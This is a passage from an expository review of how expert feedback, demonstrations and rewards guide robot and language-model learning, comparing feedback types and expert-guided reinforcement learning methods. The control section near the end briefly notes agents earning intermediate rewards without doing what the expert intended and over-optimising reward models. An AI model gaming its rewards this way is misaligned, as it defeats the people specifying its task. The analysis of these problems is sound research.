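Here c is the option the expert chose, and ψ(c) is the behaviour it stands for. R is the total reward of that behaviour. The number β measures how reliably the expert picks the better option. When β is zero, the expert chooses at random, and when β is large, the expert almost always chooses the best option.

| Feedback | Behaviour the expert chose | Behaviour the expert rejected |
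|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The route shown | All other routes from the same start |
| Comparison | The better clip | The other clip |
| Correction | The improved attempt | The robot's own attempt |
| Emergency stop | Standing still from that moment | Letting the robot carry on |

With two options, the formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with β added. The framework lets a robot learn about rewards even from actions that don't look like statements about them, such as pressing an emergency stop button. The expert could have let the robot continue, so the robot can infer that what it was about to do was worse than doing nothing.

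Suppose the main corridor route is 30 metres long, and the kitchen route is 20 metres long with five steps among the hot drinks. Each metre carries a penalty of 1 point, and each of those five steps adds a further penalty of k. If an expert who never makes mistakes prefers the corridor, then 30 is at most 20 + 5k, so k is at least 2. If k is 3, the corridor is better by 5 points. An expert with a β of 0.2 would then choose it 73% of the time, and one with a β of 1 would choose it 99.3% of the time.

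Every choice in the table gives inequalities of this kind if the expert makes no mistakes. Each inequality rules out some possible rewards, and the robot can combine inequalities from different kinds of feedback. Designers have to estimate β for real experts, and if they set it too high, the robot will treat a mistake as strong evidence about the reward.

### Choosing the questions and the environments

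Larian and colleagues used these inequalities to compare four kinds of guidance: demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. In a small grid world with two features, they measured how large a set of possible rewards remained after each.

With five pieces of feedback of one kind, demonstrations left the smallest set and emergency stops the largest. On the errand, a single demonstration shows the expert choosing one move over three others at each of 100 steps. This gives up to 300 inequalities, though many will overlap. Each piece of the other kinds of feedback gives only one.

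With unlimited feedback, the order changed and comparisons left the smallest set. Larian and colleagues proved that this holds generally under their assumptions. Demonstrations only show that the best route from a given start beats the others. They don't show which of two bad routes the expert would prefer, such as a very long detour or a walk through the kitchen, but a comparison can. An emergency stop is even more limited, because it only concerns features that the robot meets on a single route.

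The first result is limited as a guide to expert time because it counts a whole demonstration as one query, the same as a single comparison. Five demonstrations of the errand would take an expert 25 minutes, in which they could make 375 comparisons at four seconds each. That may be enough for the second result to matter more than the first.

Larian and colleagues also proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. If an office has no kitchen, no route through it can show how much the expert dislikes kitchens. More labels from that office would waste the expert's time, but one question about a different office could reveal the strength of this dislike.

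Their teaching method, HSCOT, takes advantage of this by listing every inequality that feedback in the training environments could produce, then repeatedly picking the environment that adds the most new ones. It chooses feedback within those environments in the same way. Larian and colleagues compared HSCOT with choosing the same number of queries at random. They used grid worlds and mazes with lava, with 50 layouts of each, and kept 10 for testing.

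Rewards learned with HSCOT led to optimal behaviour in the new grid-world layouts, whichever kind of feedback it used, and to near-optimal behaviour in the lava mazes. Random queries did worse in every case. Surprisingly, random emergency stops were more informative than random comparisons in the lava mazes. Stops tended to occur just before the agent entered the lava, whereas the two random routes in a comparison rarely differed in how much lava they touched. Which kind of feedback is more informative therefore depends a lot on how the designers choose the queries.

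The teacher in these tests was a program that knew the true reward and the layout of every training environment. Real experts can't state their preferences as exact weights, and a designer who had those weights wouldn't need to teach them. The experiments therefore show how much well-chosen questions could save, but a system that has to choose questions without knowing the answers will probably save less.

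### Six kinds of feedback on the same tasks

In a broader experiment, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, 2025) trained expert agents for ten simulated tasks. They took clips of up to 50 steps from copies of the agents saved at different stages of training, so the clips ranged from clumsy to skilled. Software then produced six kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | How the software produced it |
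|---|---|
| Rating | Scored a clip from 1 to 10 according to its return |
| Comparison | Preferred the clip with the higher return, leaving out near-ties |
| Correction | Let the best expert start from the same state as the clip, and kept its attempt if it did better |
| Demonstration | Used the expert's attempts alone, and ranked them above random behaviour |
| Description | Grouped similar states and actions, and gave the average reward of each group |
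| Descriptive preference | Chose the group with the higher average reward from a pair |

For each kind of feedback, the researchers trained a reward model on about 10,000 pieces and then trained a new agent on the predicted rewards. Six of the tasks involved moving a simulated body, such as a walker or a swimmer. Three were driving tasks and one used a robot arm. They repeated every experiment with five sets of feedback.

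Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, although demonstrations were best for the swimmer. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice for training language models, across the tasks. On three tasks, agents trained with some kinds of feedback did as well as the experts. On others, including the swimmer and a four-legged robot called Ant, they did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

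How closely a reward model matched the true reward was a poor guide to how well the agent would learn. On the Ant task, the predicted rewards followed the true ones closely, but the agents still did badly. On a humanoid robot, the reward model learned from demonstrations was quite unlike the true reward, yet agents trained on it came close to the expert. Developers who want to know which labels are worth collecting therefore have to train agents with them, which takes much more work than checking the reward model's predictions.

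Metz and colleagues then added random errors to the feedback. The errors weakened the reward models' resemblance to the true reward more when the models were trained on ratings and comparisons than when they were trained on descriptions. Moderate errors sometimes improved the agents' results, particularly when the feedback consisted of corrections. The researchers suggest that the errors mostly affected pairs of similar clips, so the model relied more on pairs with a clear difference.

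Combining all six kinds by averaging their reward models matched the best single kind on a simulated running robot, but did no better than the average single kind on a two-legged walker. Giving more weight to models with more certain predictions did not solve this. Preliminary tests suggested that a few well-chosen kinds work better together than all six.

The success of descriptions is less impressive than it looks, because a list of 10,000 average rewards for small groups of states is close to the reward function itself. A rating, by contrast, compresses 50 steps into one number from 1 to 10. Few people could accurately score a combination of joint angles and motor forces, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult.

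The same number of labels can also take different amounts of effort, depending on their type. At four seconds each, 10,000 comparisons would take a person about 11 hours. The same number of 50-step corrections would require half a million expert moves, on simulated bodies that people can barely steer. The experiment is good evidence that comparisons aren't always the most informative labels, but it doesn't show which labels make the best use of an expert's time.

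### Can a total replace a hundred step labels?

Metz and colleagues didn't compare step-by-step verdicts with a single check of the result, and the two large experiments on mathematical reasoning gave conflicting results about which is better. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) analysed mathematically how many recorded attempts a learner needs if it sees only the total reward for each attempt, compared with seeing the reward for every step.

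Their method first estimates the missing step rewards. It looks for the reward function r whose totals best fit the recorded totals:

minimise the sum over attempts of (r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − total)²

Estimating the reward for each step from the total for a whole trial is like working out the prices in a shop from receipts that list the items but show only the total. One receipt isn't enough, but many with overlapping items usually are. The learner can then use the estimated rewards with any method that needs a reward at every step.

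If no attempt can earn more than 1 in total, the error in a policy's predicted return is at most of the order of:

H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(N/δ) / n)

H is the horizon, n is the number of recorded attempts, N is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C measures how well the recordings cover the policy's behaviour. If a move in a certain state is five times as common under the policy as in the recordings, and no other move has a higher ratio, C is 5.

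The result is an advance because C concerns single steps rather than whole attempts. Suppose a robot passes through 100 rooms, each with two doors to the next room, and the recordings come from a robot that picked doors at random. A policy that always takes the left door uses each left door twice as often as the random robot did, so C is 2. But the random robot had only a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of taking all 100 left doors, so a guarantee based on whole attempts would involve a factor of about 10³⁰.

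Totals are enough because attempts overlap. In any one attempt, an estimate could be too high for the early steps and too low for the later ones and still give the right total. But if many attempts pass through the same room, the recordings include many combinations of ways in and ways out. The errors can cancel in all of them only if the error before the room is nearly the same for every way in and the error after it is nearly the same for every way out.

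Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome labels are no harder to learn from than step labels, "up to polynomial factors in horizon" (the number of steps, H), but those factors can be large. When they adapted an existing algorithm to learn from total rewards, its guarantee required about H³ times as many attempts as the original guarantee for step rewards, or a million times as many for a 100-step errand. They trace the difference to one part of the proof and leave open whether a better proof could reduce it. The number of attempts actually needed may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't establish that outcome labels are as good in practice.

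The guarantee is also weakest for language models, even though their training motivated the work. If the state is all the text so far, two different solutions almost never reach the same state again after they diverge. Jia and colleagues note that covering single steps then becomes practically the same as covering whole attempts.

Expert time favours outcome labels, however. At two seconds per verdict, judging all 100 steps takes 200 seconds and checking the result takes two. Step labels would have to cut the number of labelled attempts a hundredfold just to break even on expert time. (The ratio is smaller if the expert stops at the first mistake, as Lightman and colleagues' labellers did.)

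### Getting step rewards from outcomes

Jia and colleagues also studied step rewards from rollouts, in which a policy finishes an attempt many times from the same point. They proved that it is sound to reward each step with the advantage of the move, A(s, a), but not with its expected return, Q(s, a).

In their counterexample, the robot makes two moves. It first goes left or right, which earns nothing, and then chooses between two second moves. After going left, the better second move earns 1 and the worse earns 0. After going right, the better earns 2/3 and the worse earns 1/2. The policy used to finish the attempts goes left first and always makes the worse second move.

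| Route | True return | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then the better move | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right, then the better move | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent that maximises the sum of Q goes right and loses a third of the available return. The problem is double counting, because Q for the first move already includes what the robot expects to earn later. The advantage subtracts what the policy would have earned from that point anyway. For any policy π, the advantages of a reference policy μ add up on average to:

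return of π − return of μ

The return of μ is the same whichever π the agent chooses, so the best policy doesn't change. This holds even if μ is a poor policy, as it is here. On average, the advantage equals the ordinary reward plus a potential-based bonus, with μ's expected return as the potential, so the result fits with what Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999.

Developers who label each step with its share of successful completions should therefore be careful about adding up those shares in training. Rewarding the change in share from one step to the next avoids the problem. Labelling steps this way also requires restarting from the middle of an attempt, which is easy with a half-written solution but awkward with a robot partway through a physical task.

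### When step rewards save an enormous number of attempts

In some problems, an agent that has to collect its own data needs exponentially more attempts with outcome rewards than with step rewards. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved this with a task that is only two steps long. The agent must find a hidden direction in a space with d dimensions. Its first move picks a direction, and its second move makes no difference. Let x measure how close its choice is to the hidden direction, with 1 for an exact match. The average rewards are:

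first step: (1 + x + bonus) / 3

second step: (1 − x) / 3

The bonus is 1/3 for the right candidate direction and zero for every wrong one. The table shows what the agent receives.

| Closeness x | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

With step rewards, the second reward falls steadily as the agent gets closer to the right direction, so the agent can find that direction in a number of attempts that grows roughly with d². If the agent sees only the total reward, x cancels out and every wrong direction looks equally bad, so the agent has to try them more or less one by one. In 100 dimensions, the construction allows for about 640 million candidate directions, while d² is only 10,000 (ignoring constants and the accuracy required).

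This result is compatible with the earlier one, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two make different assumptions about coverage. Jia and colleagues' guarantee depends on C, and someone who collects data without knowing the hidden direction has to spread it over all 640 million candidates. C is then about 640 million, so the guarantee also requires a huge number of attempts.

Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that explores using only outcome rewards, and its guarantee is within a factor of about H of a comparable one for step rewards, so exploration alone doesn't cause the difference. The guarantee requires that some fixed mixture of behaviour would cover reasonably well everything the agent might do. The hidden-direction task has no such mixture. Learning from step rewards is still fast there because those rewards follow a simple pattern that lets the agent rule out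 directions it has never tried.

An agent that explores can also get stuck on a worse move if it estimates step rewards from totals and trusts those estimates. In another example by Chen and colleagues, the first step earns 0.20, and the agent then chooses between moves worth 0.20 and 0.19. If it picks the worse move, it sees a total of 0.39. That total also fits a wrong estimate of 0 for the first step, 0.38 for the better move and 0.39 for the worse one. An agent that adopts this estimate keeps making the worse move and never collects the evidence that would correct it. Chen and colleagues' algorithm avoids this problem by estimating rewards and future returns together, preferring optimistic estimates that fit the data.

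These results suggest that step labels are most useful when nobody can supply examples of success and the steps show which way to go. A few demonstrations can provide some of the missing coverage. Jia and colleagues show that a cautious learner, which assumes the worst about anything its recordings leave uncertain, needs good coverage of only the best policy. For the office robot, an expert who steers it through some successful errands might therefore save far more time than one who judges every step of many failed ones. This is an extrapolation from worst-case theorems, which are about the number of attempts rather than hours of work.

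### A trial with equal expert hours

An experiment to settle the question would have real experts spend the same number of hours on each kind of guidance. The table shows how much of each kind they could give in ten hours on the errand, at the speeds assumed above.

| Guidance | Amount in ten hours |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 120 errands |
| Verdicts on every step | 180 attempts |
| Names for ten sub-tasks | 1,800 attempts |
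| Comparisons | 9,000 pairs |
| Checks of the final result | 18,000 attempts |

Such a trial should measure the real speeds. The hours should include learning to use the joystick, writing instructions and redoing spoiled labels, since the time these tasks take differs between methods. The researchers should assign experts to methods at random and repeat the trial with people who understand the errand but can't steer the robot.

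Every group's robot should start with the same policy, use the same network and have the same limit on practice. The learning algorithm is harder to choose, because the best way to use a demonstration may be to clone it, and a comparison of two attempts can't be cloned. One version of the experiment could use reward-rational choice to turn each group's feedback into a reward, then train all the robots in the same way. A second version could let each group use the best algorithm for its kind of feedback. If demonstrations did best only in the second version, their advantage would depend on cloning as well as on what the expert conveyed.

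Watkins and colleagues' trials with human coaches came close to this design but were too small to settle the question. A larger trial should also include mixtures, such as two hours of demonstrations followed by eight hours of comparisons, because developers rarely use one kind of guidance alone. It should report success against both expert hours and the number of attempts the robot makes. A developer with a fast simulator would care mainly about expert hours, while the owner of a single office robot might accept more expert hours to reduce wear on the robot.

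## Whether the expert's skill limits the learner

A robot that learns to deliver parcels by cloning an expert can at best do about as well as the expert. Its training loss is lowest when it makes the same moves as the expert, so it can't discover moves that the expert never makes. If the expert always takes the lift, more recordings won't teach the robot to use a faster ramp. Cloning can filter out the expert's occasional mistakes, though, if the policy picks the most common move in each state.

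In principle, an agent that learns from reward can surpass the expert, because it is rewarded for any improvement, whether or not an expert has demonstrated it. AlphaGo Zero overtook a network trained on human experts' moves in this way. Learning from reward is slow at first, so researchers have looked for ways to use an expert early in training without limiting the final policy to the expert's level.

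A learner can copy the expert first and then practise, which works well with methods like REINFORCE that adjust the policy directly. But many methods that need fewer attempts also train a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected return Q from each action, and they adjust the policy towards actions with high estimates. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) shows that a fairly good policy loses its initial skill when it starts practising with an untrained critic. The critic's first estimates are arbitrary, so training moves the policy away from good actions before the critic becomes useful.

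### Keeping demonstrations in memory

Deep Q-learning, the method behind many Atari-playing agents, stores recent attempts in a replay memory and trains on samples from it. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) added human demonstrations to this memory. Their method, DQfD, first trains on the demonstrations alone. When the agent starts to play, its new attempts gradually replace its old ones, but the demonstrations stay in memory permanently.

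Ordinary Q-learning on recordings goes wrong because the expert usually makes only one move in each state. The estimates for the other moves are arbitrary, and Q-learning passes the highest of them back to earlier states. DQfD therefore adds a second loss on the demonstrations:

loss = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, expert's move)

The margin m(a) is 0 for the expert's move and 0.8 for any other. If the estimate is 0.5 for the expert's move and 0.4 for the best alternative, the loss is 0.4 + 0.8 − 0.5, or 0.7. The loss is zero only when the estimate for the expert's move exceeds every other estimate by at least 0.8.

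Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games, using demonstrations from a person who played each game between three and twelve times. In the first million steps, DQfD outscored a similar agent without demonstrations in 41 games, and that agent took 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD eventually beat the person's best score in 14 games, whereas pure imitation scored below the person in every game.

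This shows that demonstrations don't have to limit the agent's final score, but the 14 games include Pong and Breakout, where ordinary deep Q-learning was already much better than the human demonstrator. The result on Hero is more impressive, because DQfD scored about 106,000, higher than any of the demonstrations and more than four times the best published result for an agent.

In the other 28 games, the agent didn't beat the best demonstration. Some of these games are hard, but the margin loss may also have limited the agent. The loss applies to the recorded states throughout training, so it continues to favour the expert's moves in those states even if the agent has found better ones.

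### Letting the expert go first

In jump-start learning, a guide policy controls the first part of each attempt and the learner controls the rest. On the errand, the guide could control the robot for the first 90 steps and leave the last ten to the learner. Even in the hardest version of the errand, those ten steps have only about a million possible sequences. Once the pair succeeds often enough, the learner takes over after 80 steps, then after 70, and so on until it does the whole errand alone. The guide can be a cloned policy, a hand-written program or anything else that picks actions.

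Uchendu and colleagues prove that simple random exploration can need a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the horizon, and that a suitable guide reduces this to polynomial growth. The guide has to visit the kinds of states that the best policy visits, but it doesn't have to make good moves there. The guarantee gets weaker as the following ratio rises:

C = the largest value of (how often the best policy visits a kind of state) / (how often the guide does)

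If the best route uses the ramp and the guide never goes near it, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. The learner may still find the ramp once it controls the early steps, but only through its own exploration.

The researchers also tested how much the guide's skill matters. A simulated robot arm had to lift either any object or one particular object. They cloned guides from different numbers of demonstrations and then trained the learner with QT-Opt, a form of Q-learning for robots. The table shows average success rates.

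| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning alone | QT-Opt with demonstrations in memory | QT-Opt with jump-start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any object | 20 | 19% | 0% | 91% |
| Any object | 20,000 | 92% | 93% | 95% |
| Particular object | 20 | 5% | 29% | 54% |
| Particular object | 20,000 | 48% | 27% | 55% |

On both tasks, using a far better guide barely changed the final result. This is the clearest evidence that an expert can start the learning without determining the learner's final performance. But the jump-start's advantage over other methods depended on having few demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations of lifting any object, QT-Opt reached 92% with or without the jump-start.

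Switching from the guide to the learner at a random point in each attempt eventually worked as well as moving the switch earlier in stages, although it was slower at first. The main benefit therefore seems to come from the states the guide reaches, rather than the order in which the learner practises them. A guide can also delay learning, as in Uchendu and colleagues' example of one that stands still in a small maze until its turn is over.

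### Adjusting the expert's action

Residual learning keeps the expert in control throughout and trains the agent to correct it:

action = expert's action + learned adjustment

This suits continuous actions, such as joint angles. If the expert's program turns a joint to 30 degrees and 34 would be better, the agent has to learn an adjustment of 4 degrees. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018), Johannink and colleagues added a learned policy to a hand-built robot controller in this way. In *Residual Policy Learning* (2018), Tom Silver, Kelsey Allen and colleagues reported substantial improvements over the original controllers on six simulated tasks. Reinforcement learning alone could not solve some of these tasks because they were too long and their rewards too sparse.

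Designers often limit the size of the adjustment to keep the robot's behaviour predictable. With a limit of 5 degrees, the agent in the example could never turn the joint beyond 35 degrees. The expert's skill then limits the learner, because a poor expert's actions may need larger adjustments than the agent can make.

The robot usually has to find useful adjustments by trial and error. In *Res-HIL* (2026), a person intervenes where the original policy fails, and the robot learns from these interventions which adjustments to make. This resembles DAgger, but the person only has to correct an existing policy, and the robot can keep learning from reward.

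### Choosing the better of two actions

Another approach uses the critic to choose between the expert's action and the learner's. In *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2023), or IBRL, Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh first clone a policy from demonstrations and then keep it fixed. At each step, the cloned policy and the learner each propose an action, and the robot takes the one with the higher estimated return.

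The method makes the same choice when it updates the critic:

target = reward + γ × the higher of Q(s′, expert's action) and Q(s′, learner's action)

The critic can therefore give a state credit for what the expert could achieve from there, even if the learner can't yet do the same. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the expert's actions never appear in the learner's own loss, so training doesn't push the learner to resemble the expert. It also reports that IBRL, starting from 10 to 50 demonstrations and a poor cloned policy, reached success rates of 85% to 100% on real robots handling objects. These results matter because most comparisons of these methods use simulators.

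### Five methods on the same tasks

Researchers had introduced these methods on different tasks and with different experts, so it was hard to tell which worked best. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compared five of them using the same underlying learner, soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a policy and a critic for continuous actions. Each method had the same number of tuning trials and a million training steps.

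The four simulated tasks were flying an aircraft in a circle, controlling the water levels in four tanks, heating a glass furnace and making a cheetah run. For the first three, the expert was a PID controller, a standard industrial program that reacts to the size, duration and rate of change of an error. For the cheetah, it was a program that moved the legs in a fixed rhythm.

Berthelot and colleagues tested two versions of jump-start learning. In the gradual version, the expert's part of each attempt shrinks during training. In the abrupt version, the expert has full control for an initial period of training and none afterwards. They also introduced a method called EDGE, which chooses between the expert and the learner at random, with:

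P(expert acts) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(E − L)/τ))

E and L are cautious estimates of the return from the expert's and the learner's actions, and τ controls how strongly the difference between them affects who acts. If E and L are equal, each acts half the time. If E is higher than L by τ, the expert acts 73% of the time.

The table shows the average return of the middle half of the training runs. Each method had 50 runs on the cheetah task and 100 on each of the other tasks. The expert's figures are ordinary averages over 16 to 20 runs.

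| Method | Aircraft | Cheetah | Tanks | Furnace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 4,766 | 291 | 246 | 4,315 |
| SAC without an expert | −6,099 | 666.9 | 243.1 | 5,406 |
| IBRL | 9,536 | 813.5 | 239.4 | 5,413 |
| Gradual jump-start | 9,291 | 817.5 | 239.0 | 5,405 |
| Abrupt jump-start | 9,651 | 773.5 | 237.2 | 5,409 |
| Residual learning | 3,211 | 738.8 | 250.4 | 5,424 |
| EDGE | 9,409 | 751.2 | 242.7 | 5,416 |
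| Highest possible | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 5,760 |

On the aircraft, four of the methods roughly doubled the expert's return, while SAC on its own failed badly. On the cheetah, all five more than doubled the expert's return. A weak expert was therefore very useful on the aircraft task and did not limit most of the learners that used it.

Berthelot and colleagues write that no method beat SAC by more than about 1% on the tanks or the furnace, and that none beat the expert on either task. Their own figures contradict both statements. On the tanks, residual learning beat SAC by 3.0%. It also scored slightly higher than the expert, but the expert's results varied too much for this difference to be meaningful. On the furnace, gains over SAC were tiny, but every learner beat the expert by at least 25%. The paper's advice to use the expert without any training is reasonable for the tanks but doesn't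 fit the figures for the furnace.

The benchmark also showed three ways the methods fail, the first of which affects IBRL. When the critic scores the expert's action higher than the learner's, IBRL doesn't try the learner's action, so the critic's estimate for that action isn't corrected. Berthelot and colleagues call this a blind spot and use it to explain why IBRL did worse than SAC on the tanks. The difference was only 1.5%, with a one-sided p-value of 0.031, and it didn't appear on the furnace. The two versions of jump-start learning don't choose actions this way, but they did slightly worse than IBRL on the tanks, so the blind spot is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

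A separate test on the aircraft supports the idea better. After 300,000 steps, a version of EDGE that always took the action with the higher ordinary estimate scored 2,293. Choosing at random, with probabilities based on the estimates, raised the score to 6,109. Using cautious estimates without the random choice raised it to 5,468. The two changes together gave 6,230, so either one alone gave most of the improvement.

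The second failure involves the limit that residual learning puts on adjustments to the expert's actions. On the tanks, where the expert was already good, residual learning matched it from the first evaluation, while the other methods needed hundreds of thousands of steps. On the aircraft, residual learning scored about a third as high as the other methods and lower than the expert alone. The limit can't fully explain why it scored below the expert, because an adjustment of zero would have matched the expert.

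Abrupt jump-start learning fails when the expert is badly tuned during training, because the learner starts with misleading experience and gets no further help. With a badly tuned aircraft controller as the expert, the learner's return fell from 9,651 to −6,590. EDGE did better under the same conditions but still performed poorly, with a return of −4,745.

Based on these findings, Berthelot and colleagues recommend residual learning when the expert is already close to the best that a learner can achieve, or when the actions or sensors will be unreliable in use. If the expert may be badly tuned, they prefer gradual jump-start learning or EDGE. This advice is a sensible starting point, but it is based on the same four tasks. The comparison with SAC also favours the methods that use an expert, because their learners received the controller's internal state as well as the ordinary observations.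 Removing this information from EDGE reduced its return on the aircraft task by about 70%.

### Learning when to withdraw the expert

Most of these methods need a rule for how long the expert stays involved. Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, let the training process decide. They divide each attempt into blocks, typically of 100 steps, and use a random draw to give each block to either the expert or the learner. The probability that the expert gets a block is its share, λ, which starts at 0.5. Leaving aside discounting, λ changes in proportion to:

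average advantage of the expert's blocks − average advantage of the learner's blocks − cσ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the block advantages, and c is a penalty for using the expert. With c at 0.3, the expert's share rises if its blocks are better by 0.5σ and falls if they are better by only 0.2σ. The learner trains on reward in its own blocks and imitates the expert in the others. When λ reaches zero, the imitation stops and the learner continues with ordinary reinforcement learning.

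Blocks are necessary because a single step gives little evidence of whether the expert or the learner is better at the task. The penalty is necessary because λ would otherwise stop falling once the learner had caught up. Without the penalty, the expert still had a share at the end of training on 13 of 25 control tasks, and the learner's performance stayed at the expert's level. A penalty ten times the default removed the expert after about 600,000 steps, often too soon to be useful.

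Affinita and colleagues tested the method on those 25 tasks and nine grid worlds, with five runs per task. On average, the experts for the control tasks reached about 60% of the best final return that any method achieved. On these tasks, the learner took a median of 4.8 million steps to reach three-quarters of the best final return, compared with 5.6 million for jump-start learning and 10.1 million for PPO without an expert.

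The learner outperformed its expert on 31 of the 34 tasks. On two of the other three, PPO without an expert beat both the learner and the expert, so the guidance may have done some harm. PPO also beat the learner on five more control tasks, though usually by very little. An expert can evidently still affect the final policy after it withdraws completely, but the effect was small compared with the time saved.

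The learner's performance depended on how strongly it imitated the expert. With little or no imitation, it made no progress on three tasks with a humanoid robot. With imitation at ten times the default strength, it stayed near the expert's level on a task in which a robot finger spins an object.

In another test, the expert never succeeded. A simulated object had to slide across a frozen lake full of holes, and the expert planned the shortest path without allowing for slippery ice. The learner followed the same general route but stayed further from the holes, and it reached the goal in 98.5% of attempts. Jump-start learning succeeded in 28%, and neither PPO alone nor cloning followed by PPO ever succeeded. An expert's route can therefore help a learner even if the expert can't complete it. All these tests were simulated, and none of the experts was a person.

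### Expert solutions for language models

Developers usually train a language model to imitate worked solutions and then have it practise with rewards for correct answers, as DeepSeek did for the final version of R1. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning without good demonstrations often stalls on hard subjects. But imitating solutions first doesn't help with problems that the model still never solves afterwards.

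One remedy is to give the model the beginning of an expert's solution. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called R³. The model first continues from a point near the end of a correct solution and is rewarded only for the final answer. The starting point then moves back towards the question. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts when it starts from the question, but half the time when only the last step remains.

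This is jump-start learning with a recorded solution as the guide, and it is easy to do with text because software can restart a text at any point. Moving the starting point back in stages did only slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning, because the model's performance dropped sharply whenever the stage changed. Xi and colleagues therefore mixed starting points of all difficulties throughout training. With Llama2-7B, an open model from 2023, this improved accuracy on eight reasoning tasks by an average of 4.1 percentage points over ordinary reinforcement learning and 5.4 over imitation. In every case the model had learned from demonstrations before practising, so the gain came from using them a second time.

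The expert's opening lines commit the model to the expert's approach, but the model can finish differently and still earn the reward. It is also trained on the whole problem, where it can take another approach from the start.

A developer can also mix complete expert solutions with the model's own attempts. Affinita and colleagues cite LUFFY, a 2025 method by Yan and colleagues, as an example that mixes them in a fixed ratio. This could help on problems the model never solves, because the model learns nothing from GRPO when every answer in a group is wrong. If one of eight answers is an expert's correct solution and the other seven are wrong, the expert's solution has an advantage of about 2.6 and the others have −0.38 each. But the model again learns to make the expert's solution more likely, so the expert's method may crowd out alternatives the model would have found by itself.

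### Does imitation only teach memorisation?

The range of examples the expert provides can also limit a learner. A model that has memorised solutions to one kind of puzzle may fail when the rules change slightly, even if the expert would find the new version easy. Chu and colleagues (2025) argued that supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual name for imitation in language-model training, leads models to memorise, while reinforcement learning leads them to generalise. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) notes that the finding covered text and images, and that the models still needed some imitation first to produce answers in a stable format.

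Later work suggests that the contrast depends heavily on the experimental setup. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues used synthetic tasks and did not train their models on long worked reasoning. Other studies trained models only briefly, or measured how well they kept their old abilities instead of whether they gained new ones. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* reports that, with appropriate training data, ordinary imitation can generalise at least as well as reinforcement learning.

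The amount of data may explain much of the difference. If reinforcement learning samples 16 answers to each of 10,000 questions and a quarter are correct, the model learns from 40,000 correct answers, while a set of demonstrations may have only one per question. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this imbalance using Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models. Imitation generalised much better when it had as many correct answers as reinforcement learning, and it matched reinforcement learning when the total number of attempts was the same. A carefully mixed dataset also worked much better than solutions from a larger model alone. With both changes, imitation outperformed reinforcement learning.

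These results weaken the claim that imitation inevitably leads to memorisation, but they don't show that a small set of expert solutions is as good as practice. Few experts could write several correct solutions to each of thousands of questions. Developers can get that many by sampling answers from models and keeping the correct ones, but this requires the automatic check on results that reinforcement learning uses.

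## How much control each kind of guidance gives

An expert who rewards ten stages of a robot's errand specifies the task in far more detail than one who checks only the final result. This detail sometimes gives people more control over what the robot learns, but the robot may also find ways to earn the extra rewards without doing what the expert wanted.

### Four tests of control

Control covers several abilities, and people may have one without the others. On the errand, they come down to four tests:

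1. The robot does what the expert specified. If the expert wants an undamaged parcel on the right desk, that is what arrives.
2. The expert can predict the effect of a new label. Before rating a left turn as bad, they can say how the robot's behaviour will change.
3. The expert can change one part without disturbing the rest. The robot can learn to use a new lift and still open doors as before.
4. A person can redirect the robot while it acts. If the recipient has moved to another desk, someone can send the robot there halfway through the errand.

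The table gives a rough assessment of each kind of guidance. "Untested" marks questions the main experiments with that kind of guidance did not test.

| Guidance | Does what was specified | Effect of a new label | Changing one part | Redirecting the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Mostly, in states like those recorded | Small, unless it shows a new situation | Hard: a long straight road could make ALVINN lose its ability to take bends | Untested |
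| Ratings and comparisons | Until the agent over-optimises the reward model | Depends on the algorithm: extra praise misled TAMER but not COACH | Untested | Slow: live ratings retrain the agent |
| Intermediate rewards | Only if the agent can't profit from the steps alone | Hard to predict: larger rewards first helped StructRL's robots, then hurt them | Untested | Untested |
| Sub-tasks | Yes for the order, less surely for each step | Limited to one sub-policy in guided DAgger | Reordering works, but replacement is untested | Works in simulation |
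| Outcome rewards | Only as far as the check goes | Hard to predict: R1-Zero began to mix languages | Untested | Weak: R1-Zero followed instructions poorly |

Sub-tasks work best for changing or redirecting an agent, because they remain separate parts of the policy after training. A new demonstration or reward usually changes the network that controls the rest of the agent's behavior too. The table has large gaps because most researchers measure whether an agent succeeds, and few try to change it afterwards.

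### Guiding the search or fixing what is learned

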